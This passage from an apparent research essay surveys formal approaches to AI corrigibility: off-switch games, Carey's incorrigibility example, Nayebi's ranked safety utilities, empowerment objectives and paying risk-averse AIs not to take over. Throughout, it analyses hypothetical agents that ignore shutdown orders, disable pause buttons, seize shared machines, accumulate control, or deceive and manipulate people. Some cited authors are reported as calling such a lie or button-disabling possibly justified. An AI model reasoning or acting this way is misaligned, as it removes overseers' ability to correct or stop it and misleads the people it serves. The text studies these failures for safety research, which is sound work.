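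This agent gains 6 by asking, whereas the agent that only wanted its simulations finished by Friday gained nothing. It would still ask even if it were certain to get away with seizing the approval step, because a forged approval would give it no information about the job. Asking helps only because her answer is correlated with U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the agent off whether the action was good or bad, letting lightning decide would never be better than choosing the better of acting and stopping.

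People make mistakes, however. If the manager gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This falls below 0 when e exceeds about 43%, and the agent then does better to drop the plan without asking. When the agent is more confident that the action is good, a much lower error rate is enough to make asking a bad choice:

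| Agent's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a manager who never errs | Error rate above which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent certain that the action is good gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − e) by asking. It gains nothing by deferring, and it does worse if the person might make a mistake. Sometimes people would want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

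They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of her response) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. The robot therefore does better by waiting when it is unsure and her decisions track what is good for her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

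The agent's good behaviour now depends on its being unsure rather than weak, but designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that extra doubt does more harm when it has more actions to choose between. The game also assumes that the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about U. If there are others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere and then decide for itself. Once an agent thinks it has learned all it can about what someone wants, it no longer has a reason to listen to her, which alignment researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. This may be harmless if the agent's conclusions are right, but if they are wrong, nothing she says will change them.

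### An assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. The human can see the plan of a house but the assistant cannot, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. They work in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid and share a score, which rises by one for each correct block placed or removed and falls by one for each mistake.

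Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. It had to learn to guess the plan and act on its guesses at the same time, using a score that also depended on the human's moves. Its clearest early lesson was that touching blocks tends to lose points, so it ended up building almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each space and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, then uses those predictions to compare possible moves.

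A simulated human took the person's part in training. To build it, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions. A model that only imitated them built too slowly, while models that only maximised the score built much faster than people do, so the researchers combined imitation with planning. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a chatbot:

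| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained to predict human moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a separate test with a simpler simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the best version of PPO built 7%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to correction. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

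This experiment is good evidence that researchers can solve an assistance game with an enormous number of goals. It is weaker evidence about safety because it did not test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off. The researchers also did not make a full comparison with RLHF, because people can't easily judge whether a single step to the left is better than a step up. They discarded a variant that rewarded the assistant only for its own moves. They warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the human from building, which is why the shared reward matters.

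The goal was also unusually easy to specify in Minecraft, because the training program could read the plan and score every block correctly. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one language model could play a user with a written task while another, which also knows the task, judges the result. An assistant could not score well just by fooling the simulated user, but it could by fooling the judge. This is again a behaviour-based reward with the weakness Byrnes describes.

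### When the agent has the person wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the agent draws the correct conclusions from what it sees. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the effect of a single programming error. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and the human knows which.

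But in 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which beats the safe action whatever θ is. It is still unsure about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so it ignores her orders. Even if everything else goes perfectly, she can expect only 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Giving this agent a shutdown option doesn't help, because it ignores the order to shut down too. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, she can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. Carey also tries rewarding the agent as much for shutting down as it expects to get by carrying on. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, but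 fails if it slightly increases it, for instance by letting the agent put the button's hardware to another use. He wants shutdown to depend on something like one small component that programmers can verify, rather than on a flawless model of human values.

Giving the agent more possible goals to consider only helps if one of them is right. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies robots that learn from people's physical corrections. These robots choose whichever of their hypotheses best fits a correction, without allowing that all of them may be wrong, so a robot that is unsure what people want can still learn the wrong goal.

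Any method fails if someone builds it wrongly, as a defender of assistance games can reply, but people want an off switch for when something else has gone wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether an agent's ability to ignore a mistaken shutdown order is a feature or a bug. It looks like a feature in the example of the toddler's car but a bug in Carey's. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for both by making the right response to a shutdown request depend on the circumstances. Designers would then have to list those circumstances, and the agent would have to recognise them, which an agent with a faulty model may fail to do.

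An agent can also go wrong because the same behaviour fits very different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour π as the product of two things. Her reward function R says what she wants, and her planner p turns that into actions, with all her skills, biases and mistakes, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees π at best and has to work out both p and R. Consider the doctoral student who works through the night:

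- She wants to finish her thesis, and plans fairly well but forgets how much she needs sleep.
- She wants to do exactly what she is doing at every moment, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants nothing, and would act in the same way whatever she wanted.
- She wants not to finish, and her planning reliably defeats her own goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner (a way of turning a reward function into actions) that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching a person for longer therefore does not reveal what she wants, since accounts that assign her different reward functions can all predict everything she does.

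Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't work here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. "She wants to do exactly what she does" needs little more than a description of her behaviour. The sensible explanation is longer because it also has to separate her goals from her biases, so a preference for simplicity favours useless explanations like the first. Nor can simplicity be used to distinguish the sensible explanation from its opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of her reward and making the matching change to her planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. The argument isn't fully rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one.

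The result undermines the error rate e in the off-switch calculation. An order to stop is evidence against an action only if the agent already assumes that the manager usually orders what is good for her. On the reversed account, the same order would be a reason to continue. Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree that someone is acting against her own interests, so they must share some assumptions about how wants lead to actions. Designers could build such assumptions into an agent, but they would have to choose them, since the assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Evidence about how brains produce reward might narrow the choice.

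### When people know less, or disagree

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant doesn't. The assistant knows which version its deletion code was written for, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

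| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The expected value of always asking is therefore 1. They do better if the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0. When asked, she then knows which code it has, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint plan has the assistant act without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they share a goal.

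The assistant could instead tell her which code it has. She could then decide with full information, and always asking would be worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent able to report everything it has observed can always defer without lowering the expected value. But a powerful agent may know far more than it can explain, and giving the human only some of the missing information can make the agent defer less. They show this in a variant with three versions of the operating system. When the woman learns the exact version instead of just its first digit, the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant stops asking about one of the two kinds of code. They also prove that an agent that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her.

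The woman's payoff rises whenever the assistant bypasses her, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, so designers may want to give up some payoff to keep control. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice. Their model also has only one round and assumes that asking doesn't itself lower the payoff. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. These conditions are demanding. Among other things, the agent must know what the human has observed, and the human must never ask for shutdown needlessly.

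A laboratory also has more than one person whose wishes count. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different payoffs. Each person may have a reason to mislead the robot. A research group, for example, might exaggerate its need for machines. The paper examines how far this incentive weakens when people have to reveal their preferences through choices that affect them, so that a misleading choice leaves them worse off.

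### Putting correction ahead of the task

An agent in an assistance game accepts correction only when it calculates that correction will help. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes accepting correction a goal in its own right, and one that outweighs the task. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with the weights in descending order:

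- U₁, deference: +1 if the agent waits for approval, −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
- U₂, access to the switch: 0 if the off switch is as likely to work after the action as before, and less than 0 if that likelihood changes.
- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution: a penalty of up to 1 for actions that change how well other goals could be achieved afterwards.
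- U₅, the task: a value between −B and B.

The access term is one way to express "the humans remain in control" mathematically in a toy world, as one reader had asked Byrnes to do. To make deference win, Nayebi requires

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

with similar conditions for truthfulness and caution. In the laboratory the action was worth between −20 and +10, so B can be 20. Weights of 84, 50, 42, 41 and 1 then meet the conditions if an irreversible action incurs the full caution penalty. By acting without approval the agent loses 2 × 84 = 168 points. The most it could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task together is 84 + 41 + 40 = 165. It therefore waits even if it is certain that the action is worth +10 and that the manager will wrongly refuse. A sign error in the task utility wouldn't change this, which answers Carey's example as long as the deference utility itself is correct.

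Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent with exactly these utilities and no errors in its planning always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. Within those limits it does the task as well as it can. The proof does not require the agent to be uncertain or the human to be rational. But Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept correction and still leave people worse off. To show that the human gains on average, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever her information suggests that its plan is worse than stopping, and that keeping it off does no harm on average.

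This puts a heavy burden on the manager, who has to review every action even though she may know much less than the agent. The truthfulness utility gives her limited help because it penalises only false statements, so an agent that stays silent gets a full score while withholding what she needs to know.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that learn their utilities imperfectly. With the weights above, the chance of a violation is at most about 1.7 times the combined error from learning and planning. To guarantee that the chance is below 5%, that error must stay below 0.03, on a total utility scale spanning almost 400 points. Larger weights widen the margins, but they also multiply any error in the utilities they apply to.

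Nayebi's theorem for many rounds requires much more. Each safety margin has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. The margin for caution is always smaller than α₄, and M is more than four times α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ gives a reward two steps away at most about 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so it could hardly plan a week of simulations. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but that also increases M. His guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is even narrower, because it requires every safe step to have an expected value of at least B, the highest value possible, which leaves no room for error.

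An attacker might also overwrite the five utilities. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Given any computer program, one could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program stops. A perfect checker could then tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. But checking behaviour over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

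To build such an agent from a current language model, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by how readily the model stops, truthfulness by checking its statements against retrieved documents, and task performance by ordinary RLHF. He regards the rest as a standard machine-learning problem of gathering enough data and generalising from it. But the agent could still misgeneralise its goal, as in CoinRun. It could score perfectly on deference in every training task and have learned to defer only in similar situations.

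## An agent that protects people's power to choose

An agent might serve people without learning what they want, by keeping many goals within their reach. The manager in the laboratory may want her simulations finished by Friday, stopped, or moved aside for another project. If the agent protects her power to get any of these outcomes, it doesn't have to guess which one she wants. This approach aims at freedom, which is one of the things "human interests" can mean.

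### Measuring control in bits

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that they called empowerment. It treats the link between a person's actions and the later state of the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, and measures how much information she could send along it:

E = max I(a; s′)

I(a; s′) is the mutual information between her action a and the resulting state s′, or how many bits someone would learn about the action by observing the state. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which she could choose each action. If the manager has four buttons and each reliably starts a different simulation, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the buttons are broken and a random simulation starts whatever she presses, it is 0. With two buttons, each of which starts the other's simulation 10% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits.

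Several researchers have since made a person's empowerment the goal of an AI assistant. Empowerment is hard to compute, so they use substitutes, which *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) summarises. Du and colleagues (2020) measure how much the final state varies when the person acts at random. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, approximate empowerment with contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to distinguish pairs that belong together from pairs that don't.

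An agent that maximised Klyubin's measure would give the manager as many buttons as possible, even if she could no longer find the right one. The measure assumes she uses her actions perfectly, and it has no clear connection to whether she could get something she wanted.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) protect options in another way, which they call attainable utility preservation. Their agent has an ordinary task, but it subtracts a penalty from its reward:

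penalty = λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on some other goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Seizing the laboratory's machines would improve the agent's prospects on almost any goal, so it would incur a large penalty. This counteracts the tendency, described by the power-seeking theorem, for most goals to favour gaining power. But the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve, so people's abilities can change without affecting it. If the agent locks another research group out of a storage disk that the agent has no use for, its own prospects hardly change and the penalty is close to zero.

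### From goals to power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, measure people's power by the goals they could attain. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they build the agent's objective in stages. At each stage they list axioms, which are conditions they think a good measure should meet, and work out which formulas satisfy them.

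They begin with a single person and a single goal, which they define as a set of states of the world that would count as success. Her capability C for that goal is 1 if the goal already holds. It is 0 if the world has reached a final state without it. Otherwise

C(s) = γ_h × average of C(s′)

where s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor. The average relies on predictions of how she would act if she had this goal, how other people would act, and what the agent itself will do. C is therefore the probability that she would attain the goal, reduced for the time it takes. The axioms only narrow C down to a family of formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say openly that they took the simplest member.

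A person's power then combines her capabilities for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Here the axioms leave much less choice:

- If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it can't affect which of them gives her more power. Along with treating all goals alike, this means that I must depend on a sum of some function f(C) over the goals.
- Adding a goal that she cannot reach changes nothing, so f(0) = 0.
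- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises her power, so f must curve upwards.
- Slowing down every goal by the same factor never changes which situation gives her more power. Only f(C) = C^ζ, with ζ (zeta) greater than 1, satisfies this as well, apart from a constant factor.
- If her life consists of two parts that don't affect each other, her power is the sum of her power in each. This gives the logarithm.

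Heitzig and Potham recommend setting ζ to 2. For a person with four possible goals, of which only one can come about, this gives:

| Situation | Σ C² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She can attain whichever goal she picks, for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| She can attain whichever goal she picks, with probability ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
| One goal comes about whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits |
| Chance picks one of the four, whatever she does | ¼ | −2 bits |

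They like the symmetry between the top and bottom rows, where complete control scores as far above 0 as pure chance scores below it. The middle rows are harder to accept. On this measure, someone who gets what she chooses half the time has the same power as someone who has no choice but knows what will happen. If ζ were 1.5, the first person would have half a bit more than the second. The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1, so the designers decide how much to value a person's choice relative to predictability.

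### More than one person

An agent that empowers one person can weaken another, as Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. In the laboratory, an agent that cared only about the manager's power would have a good reason to take the other groups' machines and give them to her. Heitzig and Potham's next stage therefore combines everyone's power into a single number:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

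The sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) must be greater than 0. Suppose two research groups, each of which counts as one person, have 4 bits of power between them, and ξ is 1:

| Split | Σ 2^(−I) | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 0.25 + 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 0.125 + 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 0.0625 + 1 | −0.09 |

The equal split is best for every permitted value of ξ, because 2^(−ξI) falls more and more slowly as I rises, so an extra bit counts for more when it goes to someone with less power. The form of P follows from axioms like those for I and a few others. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P, and another is that adding a person of unlimited power must leave P unchanged. Ordinary averages fail the latter condition, since a newcomer with enormous power would raise the average even if everyone else had little.

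The value of ξ determines how far gains for some people can outweigh a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, giving more power to k people who have 1 bit each can never justify taking away another person's last choice between two options, which is also 1 bit. Their 2025 paper uses ξ = 1, which gives k = 1, so a gain for any one such person can't justify that loss.

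It doesn't protect her against two. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Taking one person's bit and raising the other two to 3 bits each lowers the sum to 1 + 2 × 0.125 = 1.25, which the agent prefers. To protect one person against a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may already seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that individuals have minimal rights. In a large population, though, ξ = 1 protects those rights only weakly.

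The agent may also split resources unequally, even though it favours an equal split of power. Suppose two groups each need ten machines to run anything, and only ten are free. Sharing them equally leaves both groups with 0 bits and a sum of 2. Giving all ten to one group raises that group to 1 bit and lowers the sum to 1.5, which the agent prefers. Heitzig and Potham find that, in general, the agent shares a resource equally unless power rises steeply enough with the amount a person holds.

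### Power over time

The agent also has to weigh people's power now against their power later, when it can't be sure how events will turn out. Heitzig and Potham use

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

where Pₜ is the combined power t steps from now, γ_r is the agent's own discount factor, and E is the average over possible futures. If η (eta) is above 0, the agent prefers steady power to power that swings up and down. If ρ (rho) is above 0, it prefers predictable futures to uncertain ones. The axioms would also allow other formulas, including a plain discounted sum of P. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula above instead because they want the agent to even out people's power over time and to reduce uncertainty.

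When ρ is 1, each moment carries a penalty of 2^(−ηP), which is large when people have little power, and the agent tries to keep the discounted total low. It can then plan with the usual reinforcement learning methods, treating the penalty as a negative reward.

But the agent doesn't always choose the best action. It picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects people to have after that action. If β (beta) is 5, it is 32 times as likely to take an action as one that is 1 bit worse. When it chooses between two actions only half a bit apart, it takes the worse one about 15% of the time. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because their formula almost certainly leaves out something important about power, and an agent that maximised it without restraint might ruin whatever is missing.

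The looseness also creates a risk. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper considers switches that destroy the world. An agent that holds one might flip it by mistake, and an agent that foresees this will eventually stop collecting them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the agent should plan as though it were very error-prone, then act more carefully than the plan assumed.

### What the agent would do

Suppose the manager and one other group have 2 bits of power each, so that P is 1 when ξ is 1. If the agent seizes the machines and the approval step, leaving neither group able to affect what runs, each group's power drops to 0 bits and P falls to −1. A better chance of succeeding doesn't make the seizure more attractive, because the agent wants to avoid the loss of power that success would cause. Unlike the agent that only wanted the simulations finished by Friday, this one doesn't stop behaving well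 once it is strong enough to take over.

The agent also has a reason to ask before acting. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants one of two tasks done but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, with γ_h at 0.99. If the agent obeys her first order, her capability C for the task she wants is 0.891. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when her answers conflict, C rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers C to 0.958, because the added delay reduces it by more than the added accuracy raises it, so the agent asks once. Their 2025 paper had the agent ask twice because the calculation left out some of the delay. The agent asks because she may make a mistake, so it has a reason to ask even when it is certain what she wants, at which point an agent in an assistance game would stop.

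The agent would also tell people what it is going to do. If the manager faces two unlabelled buttons and has to guess which one starts the task she wants, C is ½ for each task and her power is −1 bit. If the agent labels the buttons and commits to the labels, her power rises to 1 bit. The agent would also avoid overwhelming her with options. When a person chooses less reliably from longer menus, the best number of options is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably she picks what she wants. This gives about 19 options for b = 3 and ζ = 2.

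Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the objective in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. The human wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot didn't know about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned how the human would behave for each possible goal, then learned its own policy, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β = 5. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

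The robot's last step is the most informative, because a robot that stayed in the doorway would have blocked the human just as the lock did. But the experiment had only one human, so it could not test how power is shared between people. The robot also had no off switch. The 2026 paper reports no learning experiments.

### Pausing the agent

Heitzig and Potham calculate what the agent would do about a pause button. Suppose its help raises the number of goals the manager can attain from 90 to 100, and a working pause button adds one more. With one person, and with ξ and η both equal to 1, the penalty at each moment is 1 divided by the number of goals she can attain. Without a button, the penalty is 1/100. With one, it is 1/101 while the agent runs and 1/91 while it is paused. The button therefore lowers the average penalty only if she keeps the agent paused less than about one-eleventh of the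 time. Their simulation of this case gives about the same threshold. If the agent expects her to keep it paused for more of the time than that, it disables the button.

The threshold would be much lower for a more useful agent. If its help raised the number of goals from 10 to 100, the threshold would be about one part in 800 by the same calculation. The agent is usually even less willing to leave a "destroy" button working, because destroying the agent would permanently weaken the manager.

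Heitzig and Potham answer that the agent resists only when resistance increases human power, so it isn't clear that people should object. This argument holds if the agent estimates human power correctly. But people want a pause button largely for cases in which the agent gets that estimate wrong, and an agent that overestimates its own usefulness would be the most likely to disable the button.

### What the agent has to know about people

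Heitzig and Potham's agent needs to know how the manager would act for every goal she might have, but not which goal she actually has. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how she turns wants into actions. While assistance games have to infer what she wants, Heitzig and Potham's agent has to infer how she acts on what she wants, including for goals she has never had.

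If the agent overestimated what she can do, it would do too little to protect her power to choose. For example, if it assumes that she would find a setting buried deep in a menu, it will count the goals that depend on that setting as ones she can reach. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking" and call for independent testing by people who try to make the approach fail.

The agent may also have a reason to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham give an example that could describe two research groups that share machines and each have one job to finish. If both grab machines, each has a 1/6 chance of finishing. If only one grabs, it is certain to finish and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both hold back, each has a 3/4 chance. When each group knows what the other will do, one grabs and the other holds back, and with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1 their combined power is −log₂(1 + 9), or about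 −3.3 bits. If the agent falsely convinces each group that the other is about to grab, both hold back, and their combined power rises by 1.5 bits to about −1.8. Heitzig and Potham think the better result might justify the lie, but they also suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the agent predicts.

The agent can gain power without seeking it. In another example, it opens a series of boxes full of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The agent hands over the switches with readable labels. It keeps the rest, because passing on switches that nobody could use would delay opening the next box, and so it ends up controlling more of the world than the person it serves does.

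The formula also gives the same score whether or not people attain their goals by themselves. If the agent ran everything and carried out every request, people would score as very powerful until it broke down. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan as though it might fail at any moment, or even turn against human power, so that it would avoid making people too dependent on it.

### Dangerous options and unwanted ones

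More options aren't always better for people, and the agent partly accounts for this. Heitzig and Potham work out when the agent would give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases what she can do, but if she takes it she loses nearly all her other options. If she has 100 goals within reach and the agent discounts the future by 1% per step, it gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million.

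Most people would want the agent to withhold the pill. But it does so because it predicts what she would do with the option, and the same reasoning could justify keeping her from a risky climb or an unwise marriage. The agent restricts her freedom now to protect her freedom later, and it weighs the two using its own discount factor, without considering which she would prefer.

Many people also want results more than options. The doctoral student wants to finish her thesis, and she gains little from being able to reach goals she will never have. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that the agent would still be useful, because it would remove obstacles and carry out instructions. But the agent gives the same weight to a goal that everyone shares as to one that nobody has. The weighting also depends on how finely the designers divide goals. If they list running the simulations as a hundred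 separate goals and leaving the machines idle as only one, the agent will put far more effort into protecting people's ability to run the simulations.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest treating every possible state of the world as one goal. In 2025 they had rejected the similar idea that each goal should be a single final state, partly because the result would change whenever the agent's model of the world became more detailed.

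They also suggest ways to make the agent take account of what people actually want. It could give more weight to goals people seem likely to have and update the weights as it learns, which would place it between a purely empowering agent and one in an assistance game. But the more it relied on those weights, the more errors in them would matter. Alternatively, it could assist a particular person in the ordinary way but reject any action expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. This second design seems more promising for the laboratory, because the agent would have a reason to finish the simulations and a separate reason not to seize the machines.

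### Whether empowerment survives a very capable agent

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that a very capable agent could hold on to "empowerment" as a goal at all, because people's goals can themselves be influenced. To avoid being switched off, an agent could disable the switch or talk the manager out of wanting to use it. Both seem to take power away from her. But good advice also changes what people want, and Byrnes knows of no principled way to separate advice from manipulation.

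Byrnes traces the difficulty to how people think about free will. They tend to picture a person's choices as starting with her, with no earlier cause. On that picture, she is empowered when what she wills happens, and manipulated when she carries out someone else's will. But her choices do have causes, including her biology and what others tell her. The better an agent can predict how people respond to those causes, the less use it will have for the picture. Byrnes fears that it would come to see people the way a programmer sees code, as something that responds predictably to whatever one does to it. It might still describe itself as giving helpful advice, as charismatic people often do. He makes the same objection to attainable utility preservation, which also treats agents as free to choose.

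Heitzig and Potham avoid part of this problem because a person's actual goal doesn't appear in their formula. Their agent gains nothing just from making her want something easier to provide. But it loses nothing by changing her goals if she could still have attained the old ones. And in their pause example, it does better the less often she uses the button, so it has a reason to talk her out of using it.

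Jacob Cannell argued for human empowerment as an AI's goal in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), claiming that much of what people value, even fun, comes from the drive for empowerment. Byrnes objected that Cannell had dismissed the point that human desires can be manipulated. Cannell replied that every approach to alignment faces this difficulty. He accepted that an AI might sometimes find manipulation the best way to protect people's long-term potential, and compared this to a dilemma parents face with their children.

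Other readers of Byrnes's essay thought he had given up too soon. One pointed out that defining deception requires no theory of free will, because an agent deceives a person if it says something false and the person acts on the mistaken belief. Byrnes answered that he had only meant to show that a sound definition of manipulation might not exist, and that nobody should assume it does. Another reader argued that one must exist, because a capable mind divides its problems among parts that have to work together without overwriting one another's goals. Byrnes doubts that minds contain such separate parts. He thinks a person working on a small problem keeps the larger goal in mind.

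The definition of deception would rule out the lie to the two research groups, but not changing the manager's mind by choosing which true things to tell her. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) also considers an extreme case, in which an AI is already powerful, its makers could easily make it much more powerful, and other groups will soon be able to copy it. Byrnes allows that an earlier and weaker agent might share people's intuitions about free will and do a lot of useful work with them.

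## An agent for which extra resources matter less and less

The designs described so far protect people only if training gives the agent something close to the intended goal. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill look for a safeguard that would still work if the agent ended up wanting something else, such as paperclips. They propose training it so that each extra dollar or hour of computing time adds less utility than the one before, and then paying it to cooperate. Even if the agent shared no human values, it would work with people because it would prefer a likely payment to a small chance of taking over.

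### What a risk-neutral agent would charge

An agent is risk-neutral in resources if twice as much is always worth twice as much to it. Suppose such an agent thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and that a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. The attempt is then worth half the universe to it, so people would have to offer more than half to dissuade it. If the agent thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their promise, they would have to offer more than 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, of the universe. The agent would also have little reason to believe such an offer, and handing over even part of what was promised could put it in a position to seize the rest.

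A risk-averse agent would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Many utility functions have this property. Forethought recommends one with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α (alpha) sets how quickly extra wealth loses importance. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $0 gives a utility of 0, $100 gives 0.63 and $500 gives 0.993. The agent always prefers more wealth to less, but its utility never reaches 1, so even the whole universe is worth hardly more to it than $500.

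"Constant" means that the agent takes the same risks however rich it is. If it already has w₀ and gains x, its utility is 1 − e^(−αw₀) × e^(−αx). The factor e^(−αw₀) is the same for every option, so existing wealth doesn't change how the agent ranks them. People usually take more risks as they get richer, but that would be dangerous in an agent that earns a wage. Constant risk aversion also lets trainers tell whether a choice fits the function without knowing how much the agent thinks it owns.

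### Why $394 is enough

Let α be 0.01, and let the agent again have a 50% chance of a successful takeover and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment x. Taking over the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. The agent cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

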